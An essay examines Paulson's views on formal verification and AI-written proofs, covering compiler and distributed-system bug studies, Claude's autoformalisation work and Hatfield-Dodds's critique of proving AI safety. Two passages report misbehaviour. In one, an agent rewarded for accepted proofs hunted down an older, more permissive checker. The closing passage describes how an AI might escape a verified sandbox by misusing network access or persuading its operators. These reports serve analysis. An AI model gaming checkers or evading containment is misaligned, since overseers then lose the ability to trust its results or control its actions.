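Paulson also makes a claim that others can check. In his reply to Fetzer, he writes that the evidence suggests "bugs are not discovered in verified code", and he mentions a study of C compilers that included CompCert. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and Xavier Leroy proved that CompCert's translation preserves what the program does.

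*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably at fault. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

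The first wrong translation found in CompCert made a function return 0 when the answer was 1, because of a mistake in comparing a negative number. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which nobody had verified. Two more bugs produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the model of the processor set no limit on the number. The developers had left out the limit because they expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject anything too large, and it did.

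Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the verified part that rewrites programs to make them faster, whereas 49 of the 79 bugs they found in GCC were in its middle end. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations. The search had gaps, because Csmith did not generate programs that used recursion, floating-point numbers or dynamic memory, but the difference from the other compilers is still large. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on Lipton's blog, reports the result.

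Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked at IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each of these systems, several computers hold copies of the same data and must keep them consistent when machines crash or messages go astray. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it and found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
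| Unverified code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Verdi's server, for example, assumed that one read from the network would deliver a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request arrived. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or repeat messages, so a repeated message could overwrite a new value with an old one. Two of the bugs in IronFleet's tools could let incorrect programs pass as verified. The team found no bugs in the protocols themselves, although they searched for more than eight months and mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

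Both studies support Paulson, as long as "verified code" does not include the specification. CompCert's oversized instruction came from code that was correct according to its model of the processor. In that narrow sense his claim is nearly true by definition, since a valid proof rules out any departure from the specification. The studies also found that the parts hardest to get right by ordinary means had no known bugs, and that the bugs had not simply moved from the code into the specifications. The definition guarantees neither finding. Most of the remaining bugs were in a few hundred lines of connecting code, which testers can concentrate on. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for this purpose that detect 13 of the 16.

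They warn that three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small basis for general conclusions. Derek Jones (2017), writing about the study on a system-safety mailing list, objected to the comparison with unverified systems in general. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Neither study measures that.

### Which software is worth it

Paulson limits his claim partly because of cost. He recommends verification for mission-critical components and does not expect anyone ever to produce a verified Microsoft Word. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues considered a similar position, using air-traffic control and missile systems as examples, and rejected it. They thought it was impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for a real task, however high the stakes.

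seL4 is strong evidence against them on that point. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would take eight person-years, including the proof, about twice the estimate for a conventional kernel with no such assurance. That is a reasonable price for a small component on which everything else depends. The estimate does not carry over to large applications, whose requirements are harder to write down at all. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going down.

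## Does Paulson think we can trust proofs and code written by AI?

Most of the effort of verifying seL4 went into writing proofs, and language models can now do much of that work. In his talk *AI and Isabelle*, Paulson welcomes the speed but warns people not to take the results on trust. He calls the proofs "correct but messy" and says that people must make them readable. His own trials are all in mathematics. He has written little about AI-written code, and apparently nothing about proving how an AI system will behave.

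His opinion of the models rose quickly. In July 2025 he gave the free version of DeepSeek, a language model from China, the statement of a theorem about vectors of *n* real numbers and asked for a version that covered any Euclidean space. The first answer was almost right but clumsy. After more prompting, the model produced a statement that Isabelle accepted and Paulson thought was correct, though it padded the answer with remarks on the statement's elegance. The same job had once taken him most of an hour. But he said he would be surprised if the model could also translate the proof.

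Paulson gave his talk nine months later, on 8 April 2026, at AITPM's *Workshop on AI and Theorem Provers in Mathematics*. By then he had watched Claude, Anthropic's model, translate whole proofs.

### Experiments with Claude

Paulson used tools by Hanno Becker and Dominic Mulligan of Amazon that let a language model work on a proof inside Isabelle. He started with Urysohn's metrisation theorem, which is about topological spaces, sets with a notion of nearness but no distances. The theorem gives conditions under which such a space can be given distances that match its notion of nearness. He pasted in a textbook proof a few lines at a time, in the typesetting language LaTeX. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work took about two and a half hours and that Claude finished it alone. The finished proof has 275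 lines.

The Ramsey number R(3,6) = 18 was much harder. The equation means that any 18 people include three who all know each other or six who are all strangers, and that 17 people might not. To prove the part about 17, Claude would have had to read a diagram and search it for such groups, and Paulson didn't try.

Feuerbach's theorem says that a circle through nine special points of a triangle touches the triangle's inscribed circle and three circles outside the triangle. Paulson had a 214-line proof for HOL Light, another proof assistant. Claude translated it into Isabelle with the help of hints, but the result ran to nearly 1,500 lines. Some of the extra lines were needed to spell out a step that HOL Light can do silently, moving the triangle to a convenient position. The rest were needless calculation. Paulson had cut the proof to 900 lines by the time of the talk. The version he published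 a month later, described in Paulson (2026), *Feuerbach's Theorem*, has fewer than 750. He did most of the simplifying by hand.

Claude did better with proofs from Lean, a rival proof assistant with a large mathematical library. Claude translated the Fair Game theorem, a result about gambling, in a few hours and without help. Paulson wrote on his slide, "I have no idea whether it is correct".

Paulson was impressed by Claude's command of Isabelle's conventions. It chose natural names, wrote structured proofs and could move from *n*-dimensional vectors to Euclidean spaces, which had taken DeepSeek two attempts. But it broke arguments into tiny steps and repeated itself, sometimes for thousands of lines. On the isoperimetric theorem, which says that a circle encloses the largest area for its perimeter, he had to notice when Claude was going wrong, stop it and do parts of the work himself.

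### How a checked proof can leave doubt

On his slide, Paulson doesn't explain his doubt about the Fair Game theorem. Since the kernel checks the individual proof steps, he presumably doubts whether the statement and its definitions mean what mathematicians intend.

Let *X* be a gambler's fortune, which changes from round to round. The game is a submartingale if, whatever has happened so far, the gambler can expect the next round to leave the fortune no smaller on average. A stopping time is a rule for quitting that depends only on the rounds already played. Take two such rules, τ and π, where τ never quits later than π and π always quits within some fixed number of rounds. The theorem says that in a submartingale

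E[*X*_τ] ≤ E[*X*_π]

so the later rule gives an expected fortune at least as large. It also says the converse: if the inequality holds for all such pairs of rules, the game is a submartingale.

Suppose a translator defined stopping times too narrowly, so that a gambler had to choose in advance which round to quit after, such as round ten. Isabelle would still accept a proof of the inequality, but the theorem would no longer cover gamblers who quit after a lucky streak, even though its purpose is to cover them.

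In this case, trying to prove the converse would expose the mistake. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a gambler is £1 up or £1 down, with the next round always reversing the result. The average fortune is zero after each round, so the inequality holds for every rule that names a round in advance. But a gambler who wins the toss is certain to lose the next round, so the game isn't a submartingale. The converse is therefore false under the narrow definition, and the kernel would reject any attempted proof of it. Many theorems have no converse that could provide such a check.

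A reader can settle most of these doubts without reading the proof. Paulson polished the translation by hand and published it in June. The six-page outline of the development, Paulson (2026), *The Fair Games Theorem*, omits the proofs. It takes the definitions of submartingale and stopping time from earlier Isabelle work. Comparing it with the Lean original turns up one difference: the Isabelle version proves the inequality only for real numbers, while the Lean version proves it for a wider class of values. Paulson's summary mentions this restriction, but the kernel would have accepted the theorem even if the summary had not.

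Real mistakes of this kind have appeared in larger projects that use AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into machine-checked form, which is called autoformalisation. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes how Urban autoformalised much of James Munkres's textbook *Topology* in a small proof assistant called Megalodon, for about $100 in subscription fees. Bryant and colleagues, including Urban, then did the same in Isabelle/HOL, first with ChatGPT and then with Claude.

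Their instructions told the model to write only the outline of each proof and mark every step `sorry`, Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof. Isabelle checked that the outline made sense, and Sledgehammer tried to fill the gaps. Where Sledgehammer failed, the model split the step into smaller ones. After 24 active days the project had 85,472 lines and no gaps. People wrote none of the lines, but they had to correct Claude 59 times.

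Bryant and colleagues then reviewed the result by hand. A topology on a set *X* is a collection of subsets of *X* that obeys certain rules, but the model's definition didn't require its members to be subsets of *X*. Isabelle would therefore accept {1} as an open set in a space whose only point is 0. Some lemmas were also mislabelled. The one numbered 23.1 restates the definition of connectedness, but Lemma 23.1 in the textbook is a different result.

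The reviewers found no false theorems. A definition of a topology that is too broad is harmless when a theorem assumes it, because the theorem still covers every genuine topology, along with some other collections. The definition is a problem when a theorem concludes that something is a topology, because the theorem then proves less than a reader would think.

### Is a proof like compiled code?

In his talk, Paulson compares AI with the compilers of the 1950s, which generated machine code that people ran without reading. He gives four reasons not to treat AI-written proofs the same way.

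His best reason is that programming languages are precise, whereas mathematical texts contain gaps and errors. A compiler starts from a program with an exact meaning, so people can define what counts as a correct translation and even prove that the compiler produces one, as Leroy did for CompCert. An AI that starts from a textbook has to work out what the author meant, and no one can prove that it got this right. The topology project supports his argument.

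The reason is weaker when the source is a formal proof, as it was for the Fair Game theorem. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes source code from the proof assistant Rocq and automatically generates a theorem that any valid Lean translation must satisfy. A similar tool for Lean and Isabelle might have removed much of Paulson's doubt.

He also points out that machine code is unreadable but formal proofs don't have to be. This is true, especially in Isabelle, but it shows only that people can inspect proofs, not that they need to.

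A language model might also exploit a soundness bug, a fault that lets a proof assistant accept a proof of something false. Paulson now raises this possibility, though he earlier thought it paranoid to design a proof assistant against a hostile author. *Proof Formalization with Strong Automation and LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) gives some evidence for the risk. It describes an experiment in which four AI agents earned tokens for completing proofs in Megalodon, and one of them found an older, more permissive version of the checker. The agent needn't have been malicious, since rewarding a system for accepted proofs encourages it to search for whatever the checker accepts. Reading the proof is a poor defence because a bad step can look ordinary among thousands of good ones. Running it through a second, independent checker takes less work and is more likely to succeed.

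Finally, Paulson says that people "demand more from a proof than 'computer says OK'". Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true. This is a good reason to make proofs readable, but a proof can establish that a theorem is true without explaining why.

Mathematicians have begun to separate formally proving a theorem from explaining the proof. The theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that some researchers now use a Lean proof as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they write a version people can follow. Kevin Buzzard spoke on the same day as Paulson about his own long effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. A few months later, Claude finished the task before he did. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard's grant still commits him to building a document that lets people explore the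 modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will make one.

Paulson concludes that "we must inspect auto-generated proofs and make them readable." His next slide begins "Which is why you should use Isabelle", and he recommends Sledgehammer for repairing or simplifying "AI slop". He has an obvious interest in giving this advice, but he follows it himself, as his work on Feuerbach's theorem shows.

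### Kleppmann's opposite conclusion

Four months before the talk, Kleppmann (2025) used the same comparison in *Prediction* to argue that people could stop reading AI-written code. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist who wrote about verifying distributed systems for Paulson's blog in 2022, argues that most companies avoid formal verification because the proofs cost more than the bugs would. He predicts that AI will make proofs cheap, and that it will write so much code that people need a better safeguard than reviewing it. People would write the specification, and the AI would write the program and the proof. If the proof is nonsensical, the checker rejects it and the AI tries again. Nobody would look at the program, "just like we don't bother looking at the machine code generated by a compiler".

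Paulson and Kleppmann disagree less than this suggests. Kleppmann starts from a formal specification, which is as precise as a programming language, so Paulson's objection about gaps in textbooks doesn't apply to the step from specification to program. Users of a program also rarely need to understand why it meets its specification. Kleppmann accepts that the hard part will be making sure the specification states the right requirements, and Paulson's objection does apply to that step.

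Kleppmann thinks it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past a proof checker, but Paulson is less sure. Kleppmann doesn't discuss what a specification leaves out. A program can meet its specification and still run too slowly or leave private data in memory, and someone who reads the code may notice these problems.

Sometimes the fault lies outside both the proof and the verified code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes feeding generated inputs to a verified version of the compression library zlib. The tests exposed a buffer overflow, which is a write past the end of a block of memory. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs depend on, so reading the verified program would not have revealed it.

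Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, took a position between the two at Paulson's workshop. He writes in his AITPM abstract that "readable formal specifications remain the foundation of trust" even when machines produce the proofs. This seems right for anyone who only wants to know whether a result is true. The Fermat proof by Anthropic's model uses 29,511 theorems, but the final theorem is stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers. A badly chosen definition within the proof could make it ugly or useless for other work, but couldn't make the final theorem false.

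### Can readers keep up?

According to an earlier snapshot in Kaliszyk's slides, the Isabelle topology project produced 78,277 lines in 19 active days, or about 4,100 lines a day. To keep up, a person reading for eight hours a day would have about seven seconds per line. Inspecting every line at that speed is hopeless, and rewriting them all readably would take much longer.

De Moura's standard is more realistic. The snapshot has 182 definitions and 693 proved statements, which comes to 46 a day, but most of the statements are helper lemmas that a reader can skip. In the finished version, only 195 of the 806 results correspond to numbered results in the book. With the 199 definitions, that makes about 16 items a day. Bryant and colleagues did more than this, reviewing some 53,000 lines in detail, sampling the rest and publishing their findings within weeks. They estimate that an expert could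 fix the definitions and tidy the proofs in days.

But AI output can grow much faster than the number of experts. Kaliszyk estimates that the four competing agents produced about 39,000 lines a day, compared with 7,000 for a single agent, though he calls the comparison slightly unfair. AI can also help tidy proofs, as Claude did for part of the work on Feuerbach's theorem. The kernel rechecks the rewritten proof, so a clumsy rewrite can waste time but can't make the theorem false as long as the statement stays the same.

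For software, how much people have to read depends on what they want to prove. Suppose an AI proves that a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, provided it runs in a single thread. A user would have to know about both conditions, but wouldn't have to follow the proof.

"No memory errors" means much the same thing for every library, so experts can examine one definition carefully and reuse it. Proving that each library does its whole job correctly would require a separate specification for each, and people would have to read all of them, however easy the proofs were to produce.

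### Proving how an AI will behave

In all these examples, people check something an AI has produced. Some researchers hope to go further and prove that an AI system itself will behave safely. Paulson's talk doesn't discuss this, and his blog had no subject tag for AI in January 2026.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used testing library Hypothesis, argues against relying on such proofs in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One obstacle is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the model's rounded arithmetic as exact would simplify the task, but he says the conclusions would then be irrelevant to the real model.

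*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that a verifier prove that an AI meets a safety specification according to a mathematical model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds's deeper objection is that this only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the world model is accurate. He gives the example of a proposal to require proof that the output of DNA synthesis machines is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so he thinks such a proof would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

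Paulson's examples of successful verification are protocols, processors and programs, which people designed and can describe in detail. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the human body or of how people will respond to an AI's advice, so the success of proofs about kernels and compilers gives us little reason to expect success from proofs that depend on such knowledge.

Others suggest using AI to build verified software instead of deploying more general AI systems. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doubts that it can replace general AI systems, because machine learning will still do some jobs better than explicit programs. A tool that only gives advice is also easy to turn into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and automatically carrying out the answer. He still wants verification to be one of several approaches to safety.

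Verification has a narrower use that doesn't depend on understanding the AI. seL4's guarantees hold whatever other programs do, so they would hold even if one of those programs were an AI. Amazon's isolation engine, which Paulson helped to verify, likewise keeps virtual machines apart without any theorem about what runs inside them. Paulson doesn't seem to have made this argument about AI himself. A proof of isolation could support the claim that an AI can't break out of its virtual machine by a route the model covers. The AI could still misuse an internet connection that its operators had given it, or persuade one of them to let it out.
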